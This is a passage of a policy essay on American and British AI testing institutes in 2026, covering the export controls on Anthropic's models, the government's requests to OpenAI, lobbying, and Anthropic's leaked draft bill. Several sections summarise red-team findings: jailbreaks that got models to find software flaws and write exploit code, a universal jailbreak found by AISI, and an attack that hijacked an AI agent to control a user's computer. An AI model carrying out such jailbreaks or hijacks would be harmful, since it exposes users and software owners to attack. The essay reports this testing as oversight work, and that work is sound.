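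The latest American name change adopts the president's term. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026. By the end of that month NIST had retitled its main web page on the subject to match. The page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), still describes ordinary work such as research, testing, guidelines and standards.

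Politicians have redirected the institutes' tasks more than they have enlarged them. There is no sign of Niskanen's budget-maximizing director. Dunleavy's theory, in which new duties come from ministers, fits better. Britain's AISI has also gained more money and a larger advisory role, but the government offered both. Three years is a short time, though, and the bills before Congress would add duties that neither institute has had.

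State laws have given some of NIST's voluntary guidance legal force, though NIST did not ask for this. NIST published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, before the institute existed. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI offered a defence to companies that followed the framework, but legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect. A Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. California requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards.

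These laws support the critics' argument that advice can turn into rules. A company that influences NIST's guidance also influences what counts as a defence in a Texas court. But state legislators chose to refer to that guidance, and could have written their own standard or adopted one from an industry body. Texas also accepts alternatives to NIST's guidance, which makes the guidance less valuable to anyone who wants to use it against a competitor.

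### How CAISI stopped publishing

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. The reason is less well established. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, also reports that some unnamed officials connected it with the administration's quarrel with the company.

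The quarrel was about military contracts. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic, the first American business to receive that label, challenged it in court.

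In May the Commerce Department deleted from its website an announcement that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The deletion was publicly visible, but the claim that the White House ordered it rests on unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal.

Trump's executive order of 2 June then gave security agencies the leading role in assessing cyber capabilities. According to the same unnamed people, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. Some officials resented this because they thought the order had asked a new group to do what CAISI already did. A national security memo from the same week omitted CAISI from its section on AI threats. Members of Congress had noticed the missing reports by August, so the unnamed people are not the only evidence that the reports stopped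 appearing.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In the autumn, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from the news site The Information, which said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official, also unnamed, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

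This is much worse than the case of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which kept publishing bad news after Trump dismissed its commissioner. Unlike the bureau, CAISI had no published timetable, so officials could silence it without falsifying anything. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a CAISI result, but outsiders have few ways to find out when an office publishes nothing.

Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives this argument some support. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer counts such connections among the reasons AISI has more influence than CAISI. The connections appear to have done AISI little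 harm, perhaps because it still publishes results that ministers and companies can check.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected organizations, so they could fix flaws in their software before criminals found them. Herrera and Nolan report that 12 organizations joined at the start and about 40 more followed, in consultation with American security agencies. The administration later approved another 111, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis.

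On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the general public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organizations had helped Anthropic's staff attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had approved the release.

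Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower trick that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Accounts of the following day conflict. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an anonymous source at Anthropic who said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An administration official, also anonymous, said that the government had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, publicly claimed that Amodei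 refused to cooperate and that the administration acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). He also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone. As written, the order also shut out the British institute, which had helped to test Fable.

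Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) traces the order to a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

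The technical dispute was fairly simple. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models asked for the exploit code could write it, including a small, inexpensive one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check the claim, and CAISI's staff were well placed to do it. If the claim was right, hackers lost very little when Fable was withdrawn.

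CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence, and attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president. Politico named officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's leadership and export office as taking part in the first discussions, but did not name CAISI's head. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic three days after the order.

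The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognize the Amazon technique. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops more of programmers' harmless requests. DW reports that Lutnick's letter listed Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks.

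Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had provoked the order. Anthropic is the only public source for this claim, because CAISI could not publish. Lutnick explained the reversal differently. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him saying that the department's export office had evaluated the risk that the models would reach the wrong people.

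### Pressure on OpenAI

The government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model before the controls on Anthropic had ended. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, from one unnamed source, that two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI confirmed, according to Fortune (2026), that it was releasing the model in phases at the government's request because the review process Trump had ordered on 2 June did not yet exist.

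About 20 partners received the model at first. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated it and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the institute's questions. Transformer, however, describes CAISI as peripheral to the decisions to delay and then approve the model. Both accounts can be true if CAISI ran the tests and other people made those decisions.

OpenAI's own test results did not clearly justify a delay. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but could not complete one, and OpenAI rated it below its highest level of cyber risk. The government lifted the restrictions in early July. A White House official then told Axios that there had been no approval because OpenAI did not need permission (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

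That denial accurately describes the executive order, which makes early access voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival, Anthropic, lose two products in an evening, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Anthropic could have challenged Lutnick's letter in court, but OpenAI had nothing to appeal against because it had only agreed to a request.

### Abuse of power or neglect of expertise

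Critics of state power see the events of June as an example of what happens when officials can stop a product. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a Cato Institute article by Londoño (2026), argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, objects that the government disabled a model it had reviewed before launch.

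Supporters of state AI expertise draw almost the opposite lesson. They think officials overreacted to a phone call because the people who understood the model had no formal role in the decision. The public evidence is inconclusive, though some of it supports one explanation more than the other.

| Question | Abuse would predict | Neglect of expertise would predict | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
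| Who faced restrictions? | Mainly companies out of favour | Whichever company alarmed officials | Anthropic, then OpenAI on milder terms |
| When did officials want to act? | Before they had a technical reason | After a frightening report | The NSA reportedly wanted controls before Fable's release |
| What ended the restrictions? | Concessions unrelated to the danger | A technical repair or better information | A new classifier and promises about security |
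| What had CAISI told them? | Something they chose to disregard | Little, because they did not ask | Not public |

Simple revenge is a less likely motive because the government also restricted OpenAI, whose chief executive was on much better terms with the president than Anthropic's. The government gave Anthropic a legal order after launch but sent OpenAI a request before launch. This looks like favouritism, but it could also be explained by Sacks's account that OpenAI agreed and Anthropic refused. A fairer comparison would need two companies that behaved the same way when the government found similar faults in their models.

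The timing fits neither explanation well. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that the administration may have been preparing to act before Fable's release, because Anthropic had given Mythos to so many organizations. If that is right, the Amazon report was more the occasion for the order than its cause. But the NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and its concern about who had access to Mythos may have been reasonable. In that case, officials would have listened to experts, but ones whose reasoning outsiders could not examine.

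The most useful evidence would be CAISI's test results and the dates senior officials received them. If CAISI reported before the order that older models could do the same things, and officials acted anyway without giving a reason, the critics' explanation would look much stronger. The supporters' explanation would look much stronger if officials never asked CAISI. Future cases will also help, because a government that restricts models from favoured and unfavoured companies at the same measured level of danger is probably responding to danger.

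Whichever explanation is right, closing CAISI would not have prevented the June order, because Lutnick used a 2018 law and information from Amazon. Without CAISI, officials would have had the same power but fewer people to tell them whether the Amazon report mattered. Ending the power to stop a release by private letter would require changing export law.

Critics argue more persuasively that money spent on expertise is wasted if nobody listens to the experts. This argument is fairly strong in the case of the American institute in June. It holds whether or not alignment is easy, because the dispute was entirely about criminals misusing a model that would do as they asked.

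### What the testers found

AISI's results are the clearest evidence that a government tester can add to a developer's own checks. AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given it. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

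AISI found the fault and OpenAI responded, which is more than a critic of voluntary testing might expect. But the public cannot tell whether the repair worked, because AISI did not check it. In its system card, OpenAI attributes the missing check to a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI. The Gujarat researchers, by contrast, learned much of what they knew by measuring the same chimneys again.

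AISI has also had success with models other than GPT-5.5. According to Transformer, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer also reports that AISI often finds flaws that other government agencies miss.

A count of this kind can understate CAISI's contribution, because developers choose what goes into their system cards and CAISI may have found things it could discuss only in secret. CAISI also has far fewer staff than AISI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate entries for CAISI's evaluations of biological and hacking capabilities, so the company thought the work worth reporting. The card also has an entry on hacking capabilities for Irregular, a private security firm. Measuring what a model can do is a different job from trying to break its safeguards, so the card does not show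 that Irregular looked for and missed the jailbreak that AISI found.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's engineers had thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's staff combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent. Their attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

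This kind of fault would remain even if alignment is easy, because an outsider could take over an agent that had no harmful aim. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to find the problem itself, since it endangered paying customers. The company had examined the flaws but misjudged them, and a government tester with a different mix of skills corrected the mistake.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that one of them complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. This comparison was useful because many companies were deciding at the time whether to use DeepSeek's cheap models, and no developer had an incentive to pay for such a comparison and publish it impartially.

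But the same report measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, which is a more political question than whether they help hackers. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American exports, so it had a possible reason to make Chinese models look bad. Independent researchers can check for bias by repeating the test, if the methods allow it, and they don't need anyone's permission because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

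These cases are a small part of the record. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and the public has seen only a few of the results. The other evaluations may have prevented serious harm or merely confirmed what developers already knew. Officials who want to defend CAISI's budget have therefore given up their best evidence by stopping its reports.

CAISI has some support even among people who distrust regulators. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argued in late June, while Fable was still unavailable, that CAISI had the right focus and needed more capacity. The magazine, which is published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, has also defended self-regulation by AI companies. These positions are compatible, because someone who wants companies to govern themselves may still want a public office that can tell whether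 they do.

### What a law could protect

The most common proposal is to establish CAISI and its duties by statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would do this. A statute would make the institute harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and Transformer suggests that the stability might help it recruit. It would also address Winfree's objection that Congress never authorized the institute, though he opposed codification because he thought it would reward the companies that asked for it.

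Establishing the institute by an act of Congress would not have been enough to prevent most of what happened in 2026. A president could still remove the director, and officials could still ignore the institute's findings. The statute would need further provisions, which should include limits on the institute's powers, given that the FDA long claimed the power to regulate laboratory tests.

A duty to publish would have made the most difference. Cairncross could reportedly silence CAISI with an instruction because no law required it to publish. Congress could require a short public summary of every evaluation by a fixed date and let the institute withhold details that would help an attacker. It could also require the government to explain, within days, any restriction it imposed on a model and to disclose what its testers had found. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government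 should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Getting the NSA's classified tests published would be harder. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard under Trump's executive order and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The federation would let research centres that the government already funds check the assessments, while officials keep the final decision. It also wants public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early. These would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about who could safely have Mythos.

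Legislators have also discussed moving CAISI out of NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of the options, including moving it to another office in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency within the department. Two sources told Transformer that some members of the House Science Committee have considered the departments of Energy, State or War. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, so its officials have much the same reason to be lenient as the state bank supervisors had.

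Moving CAISI out of NIST would also protect NIST's other work, as CNAS wanted. But analysts told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI could share findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian agency, and that this would probably stop if security agencies took over. The Energy Department may be a better compromise because it has supercomputers and experience with dangerous technology, though it also does much of its most relevant work in secret.

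An American institute cannot be fully independent of the president, and a recent ruling has made partial independence harder. On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the export controls, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* 6–3. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Congress can no longer stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the leaders of independent commissions.

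The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding regulations or suing in federal court, and that the president must be able to remove its leaders. A commission that licensed AI models would almost certainly fall under this rule. An office that only tests models and publishes its findings does none of those things, so Congress would have a better argument for protecting its director from removal.

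That argument might still fail. The Court did not decide whether presidents may directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department, as CAISI's director does. On the same day, it upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but only because of the central bank's distinct history, and a three-year-old testing office has no comparable history. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the decision may affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants, including the testers.

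Congress has other means that do not depend on job security. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require Senate approval of appointments and prescribe procedures that an agency must follow. If an institute had several leaders, Congress could require a minimum number of them, or a large majority, to agree before the institute acted. This would make sense for a decision to restrict a model, but it could be harmful for a test report, because a few political appointees could block publication by staying away.

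If legislators want one body both to test models and to control their release, each power they add makes the institute harder to ignore but also gives the president a stronger constitutional claim to dismiss its head.

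## Interviews, lobbying and public comments

Companies whose models are tested by AI institutes have repeatedly asked governments to give those institutes more money and a firmer legal basis. One explanation, based on Stigler's theory, is that established firms expect to gain from regulation. Companies do most of their lobbying in private, so the evidence on their motives comes from people who have watched them lobby, the documents they file, and a leak in October 2026.

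### Seventeen interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with American and European AI policy specialists in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because of industry influence on policymakers. A bad policy that no company wanted is therefore not capture, and neither is a good policy that companies lobbied for. On this definition, industry support for an institute is little evidence of capture unless the institute is also shown to have harmed the public.

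The researchers showed interviewees a list of channels through which industry can influence policy and asked which ones currently mattered most in AI.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or lending them computers | 10 |
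| Information management | Withholding facts about models or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsoring articles and events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Supporting candidates, or offering them prestige | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting includes promoting a company's own safety policy as a model for legislation and choosing the measures officials use to judge whether a system is safe. A government that cannot devise its own tests will find it hard to reject the ones a developer proposes.

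Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. An economist at an American think tank thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. An executive at another think tank argued that developers had not yet commercialized their products successfully enough to want such barriers. The executive's reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 was the largest in history.

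Interviewees also disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely cared about public safety. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that they would avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up. An AI institute could give a leading developer this advantage by turning its existing tests into a national standard.

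The same staffer had noticed that congressional offices with more technical expertise were less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Companies have helped fund posts for such experts, so a critic could see government expertise as a way for industry to soften the rules. But the staffer also compared arguing with AI companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, and officials who lack expertise usually lose those arguments.

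Wei and colleagues recommend more expertise in government and civil society, including full funding for NIST. They also want non-industry funding for research and auditing, stricter enforcement of rules on officials' later employment, and earlier access to the policy process for civil society. Most interviewees doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough by itself.

The sample is small and not random. Two interviews were with people who had worked in Congress, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so all the accounts of what companies wanted came from outsiders, some of whom compete with companies for officials' attention. The table shows how many interviewees noticed each channel but doesn't measure how much the channel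 changed policy. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, and the US institute was then too new to judge.

### What companies put on paper

The one interviewee who mentioned information overload was thinking of the many industry comments on NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined such comments on a much larger scale in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collecting 13,698 responses to 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. Removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns left 2,664.

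The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. It found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations in a hand-marked test set. They then compared businesses with other groups, allowing for each comment's length, the organization that wrote it and the proposal it addressed.

Businesses cited relatively few sources in their comments, which suggests they were not overwhelming regulators with research. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

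About half of the business comments cited the business's own work, but businesses did not do this reliably more or less often than other commenters. Across all commenters, 38 organizations produced 55 per cent of these self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. Universities' own work made up 40 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 16 per cent for businesses, which contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research.

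Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study compares comments of equal length and leaves out supplementary attachments. This removes much of the volume of industry submissions, which was Wagner's concern. Citations also would not reveal a company's greatest advantage, which is its unpublished knowledge of its own models. The study cannot show whether any comment changed a regulator's mind.

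### Asking for a tester

Some of those asking for a public tester openly give commercial reasons. In July 2024, 50 groups sent Congress a letter asking it to establish the US institute by law. The organizers were Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft. In the letter, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which supported it, the groups argued that many businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they worry about the risks. They said voluntary standards would reassure these businesses, and a permanent institute would give companies of all sizes a voice in writing the standards.

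Such reassurance would help developers sell more, and it would also benefit their customers if the standards were sound. This is closer to the case for public information in Polinsky and Shavell's work than to any of Stigler's four favours. The promise of a voice in writing the standards is more worrying, because a company could use it to favour tests that its own models pass easily.

OpenAI has tied its support for the institute to relief from state laws. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, it proposed that companies voluntarily share what they knew with the federal government, perhaps through a redesigned version of the institute. In return, federal law would preempt, or override, state rules on AI. OpenAI published a fuller framework in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described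 preemption in far more detail than the methods of measurement or the bodies that would assess models. This suggests that good tests were not OpenAI's main aim, although one national set of tests may well be better than fifty.

Anthropic asked for more government power that month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) conceded that the transparency laws his company had supported were not enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted advanced models to be rigorously tested and audited, as cars, aircraft and drugs are, and the release of unsafe ones "blocked or reversed". Two days later, Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without any of the agreed standards Amodei had in mind.

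### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If alignment is easy, misuse for weapons or hacking would be almost the only ground for blocking a model. Courts would handle cases in which a chatbot harmed its users one at a time.

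Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could halt one. The judge would owe no deference to the department and would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. In Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

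Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. But developers could still choose and pay their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors, so the evaluators would have the same reason to please their clients.

Anthropic's evaluators would also not need a licence, unlike those under the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that auditors would therefore compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

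The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June Anthropic had argued that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts that position. It does so only if the proposed law was weak, as most of the draft's critics believed. Preemption was not unusual. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have preempted state laws for three years.

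Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some of what it wanted. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces Cimino's promise to revise the wording on preemption so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. The blogger was not satisfied, and thought a company's opening request showed what compromise it would accept.

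thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, had earlier concluded that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it could enforce them against everyone. Bullock was more generous. He considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable", and suggested that somebody who took safety seriously might still limit the government's emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly.

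The events of June partly support Bullock's explanation. Under the draft, Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge that Fable was dangerous. Fear of political abuse explains the lack of licensing less well, although a hostile department could refuse to license evaluators it disliked. Unlicensed evaluators would also be cheaper and easier for developers to choose among, which a company protecting its profits would want.

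### The proposals of 30 November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly asked for much stricter legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and progress in capabilities only as fast as safety allows. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would carry out the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), whereas the October draft had no such licensing.

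The government could also stop the training or use of a model whose capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that complied with the law would remain liable for harm. Anthropic's own trial waiting period is only 14 days, though Amodei wants the law to require at least 60. This may be hypocrisy or reflect the free-riding problem, which a law would solve by making rivals wait too.

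According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), few people outside Anthropic welcomed the proposals. Some thought they did too little. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay the same day calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, a government would have reason to monitor such systems even if alignment were easy. But their argument concerns systems far more capable than those AI institutes test now, so it adds little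 to the case for the institutes' current budgets.

### Companies and officials who object

Other industry leaders oppose a national regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-run regulator in the summer of 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) relays a report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

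In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he believed hurt start-ups. Yet three months earlier he had signed the administration's AI Action Plan, under which CAISI would evaluate advanced models for national security risks. He evidently distinguished between government testing of models and government regulation of them. Zuckerberg's reported objection was also to a regulator, so neither man is a clear example of opposition to government AI expertise itself.

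Critics of regulation can have commercial motives too. Sacks is a technology investor, and Meta would have to obey a regulator's rules. Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes accuse others of seeking capture when it serves their own interests.

Stigler's prediction that incumbents will ask for regulation is therefore only partly correct. Several do, but they disagree about what they want, and their market position does not explain the disagreement well. A company that is catching up has less to gain from barriers, which would explain Meta's opposition but not Musk's support for Hassabis's idea, since Musk's company xAI was also behind the leaders and received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. There are only half a dozen leading developers, so it is easy to find a theory that fits most of them.

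### Separating profit from conviction

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, so its support does not prove that it is sincere. Suppose a testing requirement costs each established developer $100 million but keeps out a newcomer that would have taken $150 million of each developer's profits. Each developer gains $50 million from the requirement. Support is better evidence of sincerity if the rule exempts newcomers, or costs the company proposing it more than it costs competitors.

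| What Anthropic has asked for | Who would bear the cost | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Liability even for companies that obey the rules | All developers, including Anthropic | Conviction, since a legal shield would be more profitable |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve later ones | Mostly the companies whose models are best at AI research | Conviction, if Anthropic is among them |
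| Tighter controls on chips for China | Chinese developers and American chipmakers | Either motive |
| Evaluators who need no licence | The public, if the audits are lax | Profit, or distrust of the government |
| A court order before the government can block a model | The public, if a dangerous model stays available | Profit, or distrust of the government |

The last two requests come from the leaked draft. The request to preserve liability is the best evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because Cimino reported that the private draft also left state liability law in place. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation publicly are much less supportive in private, but on liability, at least, Anthropic asked for the same thing in both settings.

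According to Lawfare, Amodei has also repeatedly argued for exempting smaller companies that are not working on the most advanced models. A rule that exempts start-ups is hard to explain as an attempt to keep them out of the market. They would have to comply once they became serious competitors, but by then they could probably afford the tests.

The theory fits export controls better. Cheap Chinese models are a substitute for American ones, and action against substitutes is one of the four favours Stigler listed. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that models with published weights were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told the site that companies calling for a slower pace had both "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". Max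 von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, believes many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

Better evidence would come from watching whether a company's demands change when its interests do. Anthropic's continued support for the waiting period would reveal little if the company fell behind, because the wait would then mostly slow its rivals, but it would reveal more if the company took the lead. Legislators could also ask each developer which tests its current models would fail, and whether it supports making those tests compulsory.

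Policymakers can decide on a rule without first settling why a developer supports it. Strict tests of whether models help people build weapons may be worth having even if the developer profits from them. The developer's motives matter more for details, such as who chooses the evaluators, because a self-interested proposal is hardest to notice there.

### Whom the public would choose

Polls suggest that the public wants neither companies nor the government to test AI alone. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults who should test the safety of AI systems, and let them choose more than one answer. Of the respondents, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent chose the government and 37 per cent chose the company developing the system. Gallup conducted the survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by Google's former chief executive Eric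 Schmidt.

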